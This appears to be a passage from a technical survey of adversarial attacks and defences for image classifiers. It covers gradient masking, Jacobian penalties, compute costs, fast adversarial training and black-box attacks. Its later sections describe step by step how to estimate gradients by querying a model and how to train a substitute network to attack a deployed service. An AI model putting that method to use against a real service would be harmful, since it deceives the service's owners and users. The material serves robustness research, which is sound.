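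Thermometer encoding is a published defence of this kind. It turns each pixel into a list of zeros and ones that shows which thresholds the pixel exceeds, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Under their own attack, the defended classifier kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 0.031, about 8 grey levels. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump in the encoding with a ramp on the backward pass, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

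### Random, vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defences randomly change the image or the network on each run, so the attacker gets a different gradient each time. Suppose the derivative for some pixel is +1 in 70% of runs and −1 in the rest. An attacker who uses a single run moves the pixel the wrong way 30% of the time. If the attacker adds the derivatives from ten runs, the sum has the wrong sign only about 5% of the time and is zero about 10% of the time.

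This averaging, known as expectation over transformation, is the standard remedy. The attacker tries to raise the average of the objective over all the random choices, and the gradient of that average is the average of the gradients. The attacker needs to know how the defence draws its random numbers but not which numbers it will draw.

Stochastic activation pruning, for example, sets some of the units in each layer to zero at random. Its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. Another defence resizes each image at random and pads it with zeros. Its designers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0% by averaging gradients, even though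 they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

Gradients can also become unusable when the computation is very deep. Some defences "purify" an image with a long search before classifying it, and backpropagation then multiplies the Jacobians of all the steps in the search. After 100 steps, the gradient is about 0.00003 times its original size if each step shrinks the derivatives by 10%, and almost 14,000 times its original size if each step enlarges them by 10%. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the search by treating the purification as if it left the image unchanged, or by considering only images that it does leave unchanged.

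Rounding errors can also corrupt a gradient, as they do in saturated softmax networks. Stochastic activation pruning had a similar fault because its backward pass divided by numbers close to zero. Athalye and colleagues had to correct this before their attack would work.

### Curvature and dead ends

A gradient can be exact and still be a poor guide. Consider a smooth network in which raising one pixel by s changes the target's margin to

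m(s) = −1 + 0.1s + 10s²

At s = 0 the slope is 0.1, so the linear approximation predicts a tie at s = 10, ten times a pixel's full range. The true tie is at s ≈ 0.31, because the slope grows as the pixel rises and reaches 6.3 at the boundary. In general, the linear prediction's error is at most half the curvature times the square of the step length, where the curvature is the fastest rate at which the slope can change (here 20). On this network, an attacker who recomputes the gradient after each step and moves 0.05 in the direction of its sign reaches the target class in seven steps.

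If the slope at the start is −0.1 instead of 0.1 and the pixel is already black, the attack doesn't move, because following the gradient would mean lowering the pixel, which the box constraint forbids. This is a local optimum, since raising the pixel slightly lowers the margin. But the margin starts to rise once s passes 0.005, and the network outputs the target class beyond s ≈ 0.32. Almost any of PGD's random starting points would let the attacker escape the local optimum.

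Restarts are less useful when a network has many such dead ends. Mądry and colleagues found that the starting point made little difference, but they tested only a few images and networks. A defence can make the loss surface far more irregular, intentionally or not.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 to find out how common obfuscated gradients were. All nine claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. One described a method for detecting adversarial examples, though its developers had not proposed the method as a defence. Athalye and colleagues attacked each method under the threat model in its own paper.

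| Method | Problem with the gradient | Dataset | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Staircase | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Staircase and randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Misleading gradient | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
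| PixelDefend | Very deep computation | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Very deep computation | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues considered six of these completely broken and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially broken. Their ImageNet attacks made the classifier output a randomly chosen target class on every image, so they did more than make it confuse similar classes. They could not reduce the accuracy of the two adversarial training methods below what the original papers claimed, though the claim for the cascade method was modest. The cascade method's 15% accuracy is for a perturbation budget of 0.015, half the budget for the other CIFAR-10 networks.

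Combining a masking defence with adversarial training could make a network less robust than adversarial training alone. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy for the combination, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues explained that the combined network had been trained against the paper's own weak attack, so it had not learned to withstand a stronger one.

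### Warning signs and adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of the gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than a repeated attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- The attack does not reach 100% success even with no limit on the perturbation.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
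- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

None of these signs would appear if the white-box attack were working as well as it could. With no limit on the perturbation, for example, the attack should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the whole image with one from another class. Thermometer encoding showed one of the signs before anyone had broken it. Adversarial images from a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

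Researchers still use these checks. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) compares several defences that act when the network classifies an image. Black-box attacks were stronger than the white-box AutoAttack against two of them, CAAA and SODEF, which the paper takes as evidence of gradient masking. For its own defence, the paper reports that a brute-force search near the image found no higher loss than following the gradient did, and that accuracy fell almost to zero as the perturbation budget grew to 32/255.

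Passing the checks doesn't rule out masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. They studied defences that add random noise to the network and concluded that the signs miss some kinds of obfuscated gradient. Athalye and colleagues had written that the list might be incomplete.

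A standard ensemble such as AutoAttack catches many cases because it combines different losses with a black-box attack. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) cites the history of masked gradients as the reason for using AutoAttack. But AutoAttack's developers fixed the ensemble in advance, while a real attacker can study the defence first. Athalye and colleagues therefore ask for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. They also recommend reporting the best attack for each image. If two attacks each break a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% under either attack alone but zero against an attacker who can use both.

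### Penalising the Jacobian

A designer can also try to make the derivatives small on purpose, by adding a penalty on the Jacobian to the training loss. The argument starts from the linearised distance that DeepFool uses, a logit gap divided by the length of a gradient difference. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, show that this distance d* satisfies

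d* ≥ (smallest logit gap) / (√2 · ‖J_z‖_F)

where ‖J_z‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the Jacobian's entries. The proof uses the fact that the squared length of the difference between two vectors is at most twice the sum of their squared lengths. Training with cross-entropy tends to widen the gap, and the penalty shrinks the norm.

In the linear three-class example, the squared entries of J_z add up to 7 and the smallest gap is 1.5. The bound is therefore 1.5/√14 ≈ 0.40, while the true distance is 0.67. Subtracting x_2 from every logit doesn't change the classifier's behaviour, but it raises the sum to 10 and lowers the bound to 0.34. Halving all the logits halves both the norm and the gap but leaves the distance unchanged. A small norm is therefore evidence of a large distance only if the gap has not shrunk with it.

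Jakubovitz and Giryes first trained their networks as usual and then continued with the penalty. They measured robustness by the average length of DeepFool's perturbation, divided by the length of the image:

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST perturbation | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.08% | 0.207 | 88.79% | 0.0121 |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 0.224 | 88.88% | 0.0123 |
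| Penalty on the loss gradient | 99.25% | 0.234 | 88.56% | 0.0143 |
| Penalty on differences between rows | 98.64% | 0.290 | 88.91% | 0.0208 |
| Penalty on the Jacobian | 98.44% | 0.342 | 89.16% | 0.0342 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00% | 0.363 | 88.49% | 0.0603 |

The Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the perturbation needed to fool the network on CIFAR-10, with no loss of accuracy. It also helped against the fast gradient sign method. Against JSMA, it was the best single defence on CIFAR-10, but the penalty on the loss gradient did better on MNIST.

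These tests favour the defence, because DeepFool moves by the same linearised distance that the penalty is meant to increase. If the penalty made the network flat at x but steep a little further away, DeepFool could take much too long a first step and return a large perturbation even though a small one exists. Jakubovitz and Giryes did not include PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack or black-box attacks in their main comparison.

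### The cost of the penalty

The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared lengths of all K rows, so computing it exactly takes K backward passes for every training image. The designer must then differentiate the result with respect to the weights. Jakubovitz and Giryes say that the method adds one backpropagation step, but also that it needs the norms of K gradients.

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, avoid the K passes with a random projection. They draw a random list v of K weights with length 1, compute vᵀJ_z in one backward pass, and multiply its squared length by K. The result equals the squared norm on average:

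‖J_z‖_F² = K · average of ‖vᵀJ_z‖²

In the three-class example, the weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give estimates of 12, 3 and 6, whose average is the true value, 7. A single estimate can be far off, but the errors partly cancel when the designer trains on many images at once. With 100 images per training step, Hoffman and colleagues found that one projection per image worked almost as well as the exact norm. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST and up to twice as long in their other tests.

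*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already used the same estimate to improve accuracy on ordinary data, and found that penalising J_z worked somewhat better than penalising J_p. One possible reason is that a network can shrink J_p just by becoming more confident, since the derivatives of the probabilities vanish under saturation. This would reduce the penalty by masking the gradients. The random-projection technique is still in use. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives one version with random weights on the outputs and another with random directions in the input.

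On MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues' penalty reduced the Jacobian's norm from 32.9 to 1.1 while test accuracy stayed at about 99%. The network also resisted PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack better than an adversarially trained one. However, the adversarial training used one-step perturbations of at most 0.01, while PGD could change each pixel by up to 32/255, or about 0.125. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the penalty would fare against adversarial training with perturbations as large as PGD's.

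### Does a small Jacobian mean robustness?

Jakubovitz and Giryes bound only the linearised distance, so their result guarantees nothing about the true distance. In the curved example, where m(s) = −1 + 0.1s + 10s², the slope at the start is only 0.1, so the linearised distance is 10, but the true distance is 0.31. A penalty that acts only at the training images could produce a network like this, weakening the attacker's first step without stopping the later ones.

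A guarantee requires a limit on the slope throughout a region around x. If the margin's gradient is nowhere longer than S, no perturbation shorter than the gap divided by S can change the class. In the curved example, the slope stays below 6.4 up to the tie, which guarantees a distance of about 0.16. This certified distance is only half the true one, but no attack within it can succeed. For a deep network, it is hard to find an S that is both provable and small enough to be useful.

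Without such a proof, the best evidence comes from stronger attacks. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) reports that Jacobian penalties improved accuracy under PGD, but PGD results alone cannot show whether a model is robust or only masking its gradients. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tested with AutoAttack. They trained a Swin transformer, a modern image classifier, on unaltered ImageNet photographs and penalised the sum of the absolute entries of the loss gradient. Multiplying this sum by ε gives the rise in loss that the linear approximation predicts for an L-infinity attack.

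| Training | Unaltered images | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The last three columns give accuracy under AutoAttack at each budget. Training with the penalty achieved more than 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and took 63% of the computing time per batch. Accuracy under PGD fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew, so the network did not show that warning sign of masking. The penalty covers only one weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, but these results are good evidence that training for small gradients can make a network robust to more than the first step of an attack.

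The result depended on the network's activation functions. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the same penalty to a ResNet-50 with ReLU units, the network lost much of its ordinary accuracy and gained almost no robustness. After they replaced the ReLUs with GELUs, which have a similar shape but no corner, the penalty worked almost as well as adversarial training. The gradient of a ReLU network changes in jumps, so a small gradient at one point does little to limit the gradient just beyond the next corner. In a smooth network, the gradients at nearby points are more closely linked. This difference may also explain why earlier studies of gradient penalties found only limited robustness.

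Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also report a case in which small gradients did not indicate robustness. Ten steps of PGD failed to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 on about 25 of 10,000 images (0.25%). The sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries averaged 0.03 on these images and 3,021 on the images where PGD succeeded. AutoAttack nevertheless succeeded on every image where PGD had failed, and saturation is the likely cause of the small gradients.

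### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou and colleagues claim that a different way of training can disrupt gradient-based attacks without any explicit penalty. They treat classification as a one-move game in which the network picks a class at random according to its probabilities and receives a reward of 1 if the class is correct and 0 if not. Half of the time, the training procedure instead picks any class with equal chance. Training a six-layer network this way on CIFAR-10 took about 300 minutes, compared with 20 for ordinary training.

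They argue that the noise in this procedure leaves the trained network with smaller and less stable input gradients. During a PGD attack on the ordinary network, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the network trained by reinforcement learning, the similarity fell to about −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before. The gradients were also about a sixth as long, but this should matter little because every PGD step in these tests has the same length before projection. The reversals are a more plausible cause of the attack's failure, and would be expected if the steps were too long for the curvature of the loss.

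Zou and colleagues tested for masking with several other attacks. The table gives the accuracy of the six-layer networks on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 budget 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| PGD, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Square, the black-box attack in AutoAttack | 11.6% | 11.96% |

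The large advantage appears only under L2 PGD. Adversarial images from the ordinary network reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.29%, far below its accuracy under PGD with full access to its gradients. Athalye and colleagues count a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack as a warning sign. Another is the small drop in accuracy, from 71.17% to 55.77%, when the L2 budget rose from 0.5 to 7.0. Zou and colleagues accept that the training makes adversarial examples harder to find with gradients but does not remove them.

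The L2 test seems to have been weak even against ordinary networks. A budget of 7.0 lets an attack change each colour value by about 32 grey levels on average and is 14 times the budget that RobustBench uses. Yet PGD left an ordinary ResNet-18 with 46.08% accuracy and a pretrained one with 67.61%. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack had needed only tiny changes to make an undefended CIFAR-10 network misclassify every image. A failure of PGD is at least as likely to explain the ResNet results as smoother representations in deeper networks, the explanation that Zou and colleagues give. The jump from 5% to 56% may therefore mainly reflect a difference in how well PGD works on the two networks.

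The margin provably cannot fall by more than a constant times the distance PGD has moved from the original image x. If the steps cancel out, PGD stays too close to x to eliminate the margin. But this bound covers only the points PGD visits, and another attack may move straight to an adversarial example at the same distance from x.

Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave better results. On CIFAR-10, the combination kept 32.41% accuracy under the Square attack, compared with 19.55% for ordinary adversarial training, so its advantage there is not limited to PGD. The difference was only about one percentage point on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. On ImageNet-100, the combination was also much less accurate on unaltered images, at 45.92% compared with 58.00%.

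Zou and colleagues produced all of these results in their own experiments, and they leave certified bounds and attacks designed for their classifiers to future work. One simple adaptive attack would start PGD from adversarial images made using an ordinary network, since most of those images already fool the network trained by reinforcement learning alone.

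## The cost of repeating the computation

A tester who suspects gradient masking runs more attacks, with more steps, starting points and loss functions, all of which require computing more gradients. A thorough test can take thousands of gradients per image, and training a network on adversarial examples takes many millions in total.

### Counting in forward passes

A convenient unit of cost is the forward pass, one evaluation of the network on one image. A backward pass takes about as much computation again, so one gradient costs two units. The cost of attacking one image is then

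steps × restarts × target classes × gradients per step × cost of one gradient

Several gradients at the same image can share a forward pass, so computing G of them takes 1 + G units instead of 2G. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, count the same way, so projected gradient descent (PGD) with 20 to 100 steps comes to 40 to 200 forward passes.

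| Attack, one run on one image | Calculation | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 1 × 2 | 2 |
| DeepFool, 10 classes | 3 × (1 + 10) | 33 |
| JSMA with logits, MNIST | 16 × (1 + 2) | 48 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 × 2 | 80 |
| DeepFool, 1,000 classes | 3 × (1 + 1,000) | 3,003 |
| AutoAttack | four attacks | at least 8,800 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 20 × 10,000 × 2 | up to 400,000 |

The JSMA row assumes 16 steps with two backward passes each, enough to change 32 pixels, the average for a successful attack on a digit. An attack that fails runs to the cap of 56 steps and takes 168 passes. The row leaves out the search over pairs of pixels. Papernot and colleagues originally computed the derivatives one pixel at a time, which would raise the total from 48 passes to roughly 12,600.

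DeepFool's running time depends almost entirely on how many classes it considers. In the timings that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published for GoogLeNet, DeepFool took ten times as long as the fast gradient sign method. Based on the table, it would take about 1,500 times as long with the gradients of all 1,000 classes, so the published runs probably considered only a few.

The last row uses the settings from Carlini and Wagner's comparison of objectives, with 20 values of the constant c and 10,000 steps for each. Most of those steps were a precaution, since the optimiser came within 5% of the best result in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time. A tester who accepts that level of accuracy can stop at 1,000 steps for each value, which reduces the row's total to 40,000.

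The same number of computations can take different amounts of time, because a graphics processor can handle many images together. When Combey and colleagues attacked 1,000 digits in a single batch, JSMA took about 250 seconds instead of more than an hour. Their Taylor version took about as long, although it had been faster one image at a time. A batch finishes only when its slowest image does, so saving steps on the average image makes little difference to the running time.

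### What AutoAttack runs

Croce and Hein chose these settings for AutoAttack:

| Attack | Runs × steps | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 × 100 | 200 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 × 100 | 1,800 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 × 100 | at least 1,800 |
| Square | 1 × 5,000 | 5,000 |

APGD needs one forward and one backward pass per step, and FAB needs at least as much computation per step. Square is a random search that never computes a gradient, but it accounts for more than half of the total computation.

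For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the full suite would take 88 million forward passes. A tester can avoid many of these passes by dropping an image as soon as one attack succeeds. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, classifies 87.14% of unaltered images correctly and 44.75% after the first attack. Only 4,475 images then need the other three attacks, and the total falls to about 40 million passes. A more robust network takes longer to test because more images need the later attacks.

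More computation does not necessarily give a better estimate. In its developers' own tests, one CIFAR-10 defence kept 52.81% accuracy against 180 restarts of a 200-step attack, which took 72,000 forward passes per image. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 52.84% with about an eighth of the computation.

Researchers still cut the suite down to save time. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs the same four attacks on 1,024 validation images. At that sample size, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tests a quarter of the CIFAR images, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, and leaves out FAB, which it describes as much less effective than the other attacks. It argues that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed within a few steps and that extra steps rarely break the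 robust ones.

If that version keeps nine target classes and all 5,000 of Square's queries, the computation per image falls only from 8,800 to 5,800, so most of the reduction comes from testing fewer images. Leaving out FAB is usually harmless, but in Croce and Hein's tests, FAB was the strongest single attack on five of the 28 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks, beating targeted APGD by up to 2.4 percentage points.

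### Limiting the target classes

Running a targeted attack on every wrong class multiplies the computation by K − 1. With 40-step PGD, this takes 720 forward passes per image on CIFAR-10 and 79,920 on ImageNet.

AutoAttack tries only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, which is every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet. This restriction makes sense because a class with a very low logit is rarely the easiest to reach. Carlini and Wagner instead drew 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random to estimate the easiest and hardest targets for each image. Each sample had only about a 10% chance of containing the easiest of all the classes, so their distances are likely too large for the easiest class and too small for the hardest.

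With a fixed target class, FAB also doesn't need to compute the full Jacobian. Croce and Hein compared five untargeted runs with nine targeted ones. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted runs take at least 5 × 100 × 11 = 5,500 forward passes and the targeted runs about 1,800, yet the targeted runs usually reduced accuracy more. On ImageNet, the untargeted runs would take over 500,000 forward passes, and Croce and Hein did not attempt them.

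In the same comparison for APGD, the nine targeted runs used 1,800 forward passes, compared with 1,000 for the five untargeted runs, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

### Stopping a search that repeats itself

According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), evaluations with PGD often run for 1,000 steps or more. Many of these steps are wasted, as the modified three-class example shows. The attacker needs an L-infinity budget of just over 0.625 to reach class 2. With a budget of 0.6 and steps of 0.1, the search arrives at (0.4, 0.7) after six steps. By then x_1 has reached its limit and only x_2 can change, so the search moves to (0.4, 0.8) on the seventh step and returns to (0.4, 0.7) on the eighth.

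A network without random components gives the same gradient at the same point, so this search will alternate between the two points forever. The tester can stop after eight steps because the other 992 would find nothing new. This shortcut works only with a fixed step size and no momentum, since otherwise the search could move somewhere else from the same point.

### Attacks inside the training loop

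The extra computation matters most in adversarial training, because the designer has to attack every image again each time the network trains on it. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes per image. An input gradient takes about two, because it doesn't require derivatives with respect to the weights. Ten steps of PGD therefore add 20 forward passes, raising the total from 3 to 23, nearly eight times as much. Hou and colleagues put the factor at around ten.

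CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If training uses each image 200 times, the designer has to run the attack 10 million times. Training then takes about 230 million forward passes, compared with 30 million for ordinary training and 40 million for testing Mądry and colleagues' network with AutoAttack.

Researchers proposed three ways to reduce this computation in 2019 and 2020. Shafahi and colleagues (2019) use the same backward pass to get the gradients for both the weights and the input. Backpropagation for the weights already computes most of what the input gradient requires, so continuing it to the pixels takes little extra computation. The designer shows the network the same batch of images several times in a row and updates both the weights and the perturbation after each pass. With eight repetitions, each image receives eight attack steps. If the designer also makes an eighth as many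 passes through the dataset, the total computation is about the same as for ordinary training.

The perturbation is always slightly out of date because its latest step uses a gradient from before the weights changed. This makes the attack weaker than PGD against a fixed network. The network also trains on the same images several times in a row, which makes successive weight updates less varied.

Zhang and colleagues (2019) avoid most of the backward pass by using the fact that the Jacobian is a product of one matrix per layer. They run the full network once and store the derivatives of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. For the next few steps, they hold these derivatives fixed and recompute only the first layer. Five full gradients with three updates each give 15 attack steps. If the first layer accounts for a twentieth of the network's computation, these steps take about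 as much computation as 11.5 forward passes, compared with 30 for 15 steps of PGD.

In the modified three-class example, this shortcut doesn't change the attacker's steps, because the only ReLU is in the first layer and everything above it is linear apart from the softmax. At x = (1, 0.5), the stored derivatives of log p_2 are −1.572 for x_1, 0.846 for x_2 and −2.394 for the hidden unit's output. When x_2 passes 0.75, the hidden unit switches on and the derivative for x_2 becomes 0.846 − 2.394 = −1.548. The attacker therefore takes the same seven steps as before but computes the full gradient only once. In a deep network, most of the ReLUs are in the higher layers. The stored derivatives don't account for any of these that switch, and the error grows with the number of updates between full passes.

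Wong and colleagues (2020) take only one attack step but start it from a random point within the perturbation budget. Training then takes about as much computation as 5 forward passes per image, instead of 23. Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step training had failed against multi-step attacks. The random start is meant to prevent this by making the step end at a different point each time.

Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with each method, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

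| Training method | Unaltered images | Originally reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Gradient reuse | 86.11% | 46.19% | 41.47% |
| First layer only | 87.20% | 47.98% | 44.83% |
| One step, random start | 83.34% | 46.06% | 43.21% |

All three shortcuts come within 3 percentage points of full PGD training under attack, and the first-layer method does slightly better. The networks and training schedules may differ, so small gaps mean little. Gradient reuse falls furthest below its reported accuracy, which suggests that its original evaluation was the weakest of the four.

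### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also fail completely, a problem researchers call catastrophic overfitting. The network keeps its accuracy under the one-step attack used in training, but its accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, often within a short stretch of training.

A one-pixel example shows how it can happen. Let ε be the budget, and suppose that raising the pixel by s changes the target's margin over the correct class to

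m(s) = −1 + 6(s/ε)(1 − s/ε)

The slope at s = 0 is positive, so the one-step attack raises the pixel by the full ε. At that point the margin is −1 again and the classifier is still correct. Halfway along the step, the margin is 0.5 and the classifier outputs the target class. Training on the ends of such steps does not penalize errors in between. It can even produce this shape, because bending the loss this way is an easy way to defeat a one-step attack. This is a form of gradient masking, and PGD with steps of ε/4 breaks it immediately.

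*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* compares several training methods that need little computation on CIFAR-10. It reports their accuracies under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 43.17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient reuse (FreeAT) | 40.23% | 28.04% | 0% | 0% |
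| One step, stronger noise (N-FGSM) | 44.43% | 30.32% | 19.06% | 6.78% |
| One step, aligned gradients (GradAlign) | 44.82% | 30.05% | 19.60% | 7.89% |

A larger perturbation budget lowers any network's accuracy, but usually gradually, so a fall from 43.17% to exactly zero between 8/255 and 12/255 suggests catastrophic overfitting. Gradient reuse fails in the same way at a slightly larger budget.

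The last two methods avoid the collapse. N-FGSM adds more noise before the step and does not clip the result back to the budget. GradAlign penalises the network when the input gradients at an image and at a random nearby point have different directions, which discourages the bend in the one-pixel example. The penalty requires computing extra gradients, which reduces the time saved.

A designer who keeps to the simplest one-step method can at least detect the problem early by running PGD on a few images at regular intervals. If accuracy under PGD suddenly drops while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high, the designer can restore earlier weights.

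### Skipping layers and predicting gradients

Hou and colleagues reduce the cost of PGD by reusing results from one step in the next. They measured how much the input to each layer of a ResNet-18 changed between successive steps on CIFAR-10. In an ordinarily trained network, the relative change at the start was 1.2% in the first layer and 46.7% in the 17th. Three steps later, the figures were 0.7% and 12.0%. The inputs changed even less in adversarially trained networks.

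The attack by Hou and colleagues recomputes a layer only if its input has changed by more than a threshold since the previous step, and otherwise reuses the old output. Automatic differentiation software treats a reused output as a constant and returns a zero gradient, so they instead multiply the derivatives from the layers above by the layer's weights, as if it had run normally. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the attack reduced accuracy more than PGD did at every level of computation they tried, and its advantage was largest when little computation was allowed.

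The method was also used in adversarial training. The threshold began at 10% and fell to zero over 200 rounds, so the early attacks took little computation and the late ones were exact. Accuracy under attack dropped sharply between rounds 25 and 50 but recovered as the threshold fell. At the best setting, the network nearly matched one trained with ordinary PGD and took under 30% of the computation to train.

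That figure probably overstates the time saved. In the published algorithm, the backward pass still multiplies by every layer's weights, including those of the skipped layers. If the forward and backward passes take equal amounts of computation, skipping forward work alone can save at most half of the attack's total computation.

In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) predict the gradient from a forward pass instead of computing it with a backward pass. On language models, this gave 532% more successful attacks per unit of time, but a lower success rate.

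### Estimating gradients from queries

A black-box attacker cannot run a backward pass and has to query the model instead. Each query is one forward pass on the owner's computer. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient for an input with d dimensions by finite differences, using d + 1 queries. That is 785 queries for an MNIST digit and 268,204 for an input to Inception v3. Forty steps of PGD would then need 31,400 queries for the digit and 10.7 million for the Inception input, compared with 80 forward passes for an attacker who has the weights.

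Every query returns the probabilities of all K classes, so the same d + 1 queries give an estimate of the whole Jacobian. Estimating even one row takes many queries, but the other rows require no additional ones, unlike in the white-box case, where each extra row requires more computation.

Sampling methods use fewer queries and accept a noisier gradient. ZOO estimates the derivatives of only a few features at each step and changes those. NES and SPSA move all the features together along a random direction u, as Baydin and colleagues do in forward mode, but measure the slope with two queries, one on each side of x:

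estimate = u · [f(x + hu) − f(x − hu)] / (2h)

Here f is the number the attacker wants to raise and h is a small distance. The attacker averages the estimates from n random directions, which takes 2n queries.

If the entries of u are +1 and −1, as in SPSA, a short step along the average raises f about √(n/(n + d)) times as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. With 100 queries per step, this factor is about 0.24 for an MNIST digit and 0.018 for a photograph with 150,528 features. Quadrupling the queries only doubles the photograph's factor, to 0.036. Attackers therefore do better with many rough steps than with a few accurate ones.

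Ciosek and colleagues wrote in 2026 that these methods typically need hundreds to thousands of evaluations per example. Croce and Hein tested Square, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, with 5,000 queries. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, Square changed the answer on 39% of the images the network had classified correctly, compared with 49% for the full AutoAttack. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, the figures were 26% and 56%. On eight of the nine MNIST networks, however, Square reduced accuracy more than any of the white-box attacks did, and on the ninth it tied with the best of them at 0% accuracy.

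These results are for adversarially trained networks and attacks that accept any wrong class. Attacking an undefended network should take fewer queries, and forcing a chosen class should take more. The number of queries needed against a real service also depends on what it returns. Rounded probabilities can hide the small differences that the estimates rely on, and some services return only the label. Some attacks use labels alone. HopSkipJumpAttack, for example, starts from an image that is already misclassified and moves it closer to the original.

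### Training a substitute with the Jacobian

Another approach is to spend the queries on training data. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a substitute network to imitate the target and attacked the substitute with exact gradients. Their attacker sees only labels and has no large dataset. The method, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, works as follows:

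1. Collect a small set of images, about ten per class, and have the target label them.
2. Train the substitute on these labels.
3. For each image x, take the row of the substitute's Jacobian for the class that the target gave it, and create a new image x + λ · sign(row).
4. Have the target label the new images, add them to the training set, and return to the second instruction.

The new images lie in directions in which the substitute's output changes quickly, where another label gives the attacker the most information about the target. Substitutes trained on images with random noise failed to learn. Each image requires only one row of the Jacobian, which can be computed in one backward pass.

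Papernot and colleagues found that reversing the sign of λ every few rounds produced a better copy. Against one neural network, the share of inputs that the copy labeled the same way as the target rose from 78.01% to 89.28%. They suggested that images moved repeatedly in the same direction eventually leave the valid range. There is another possible reason in the three-class example. At x = (1, 0.5), the network predicts class 1, and the signs of that class's row of J_p are (1, −1). Setting λ = 0.1 gives the new input (1.1, 0.4), which is outside the box and further from the boundary with class 2. Setting λ = −0.1 gives (0.9, 0.6), which is closer to the boundary, where the attacker most needs labels.

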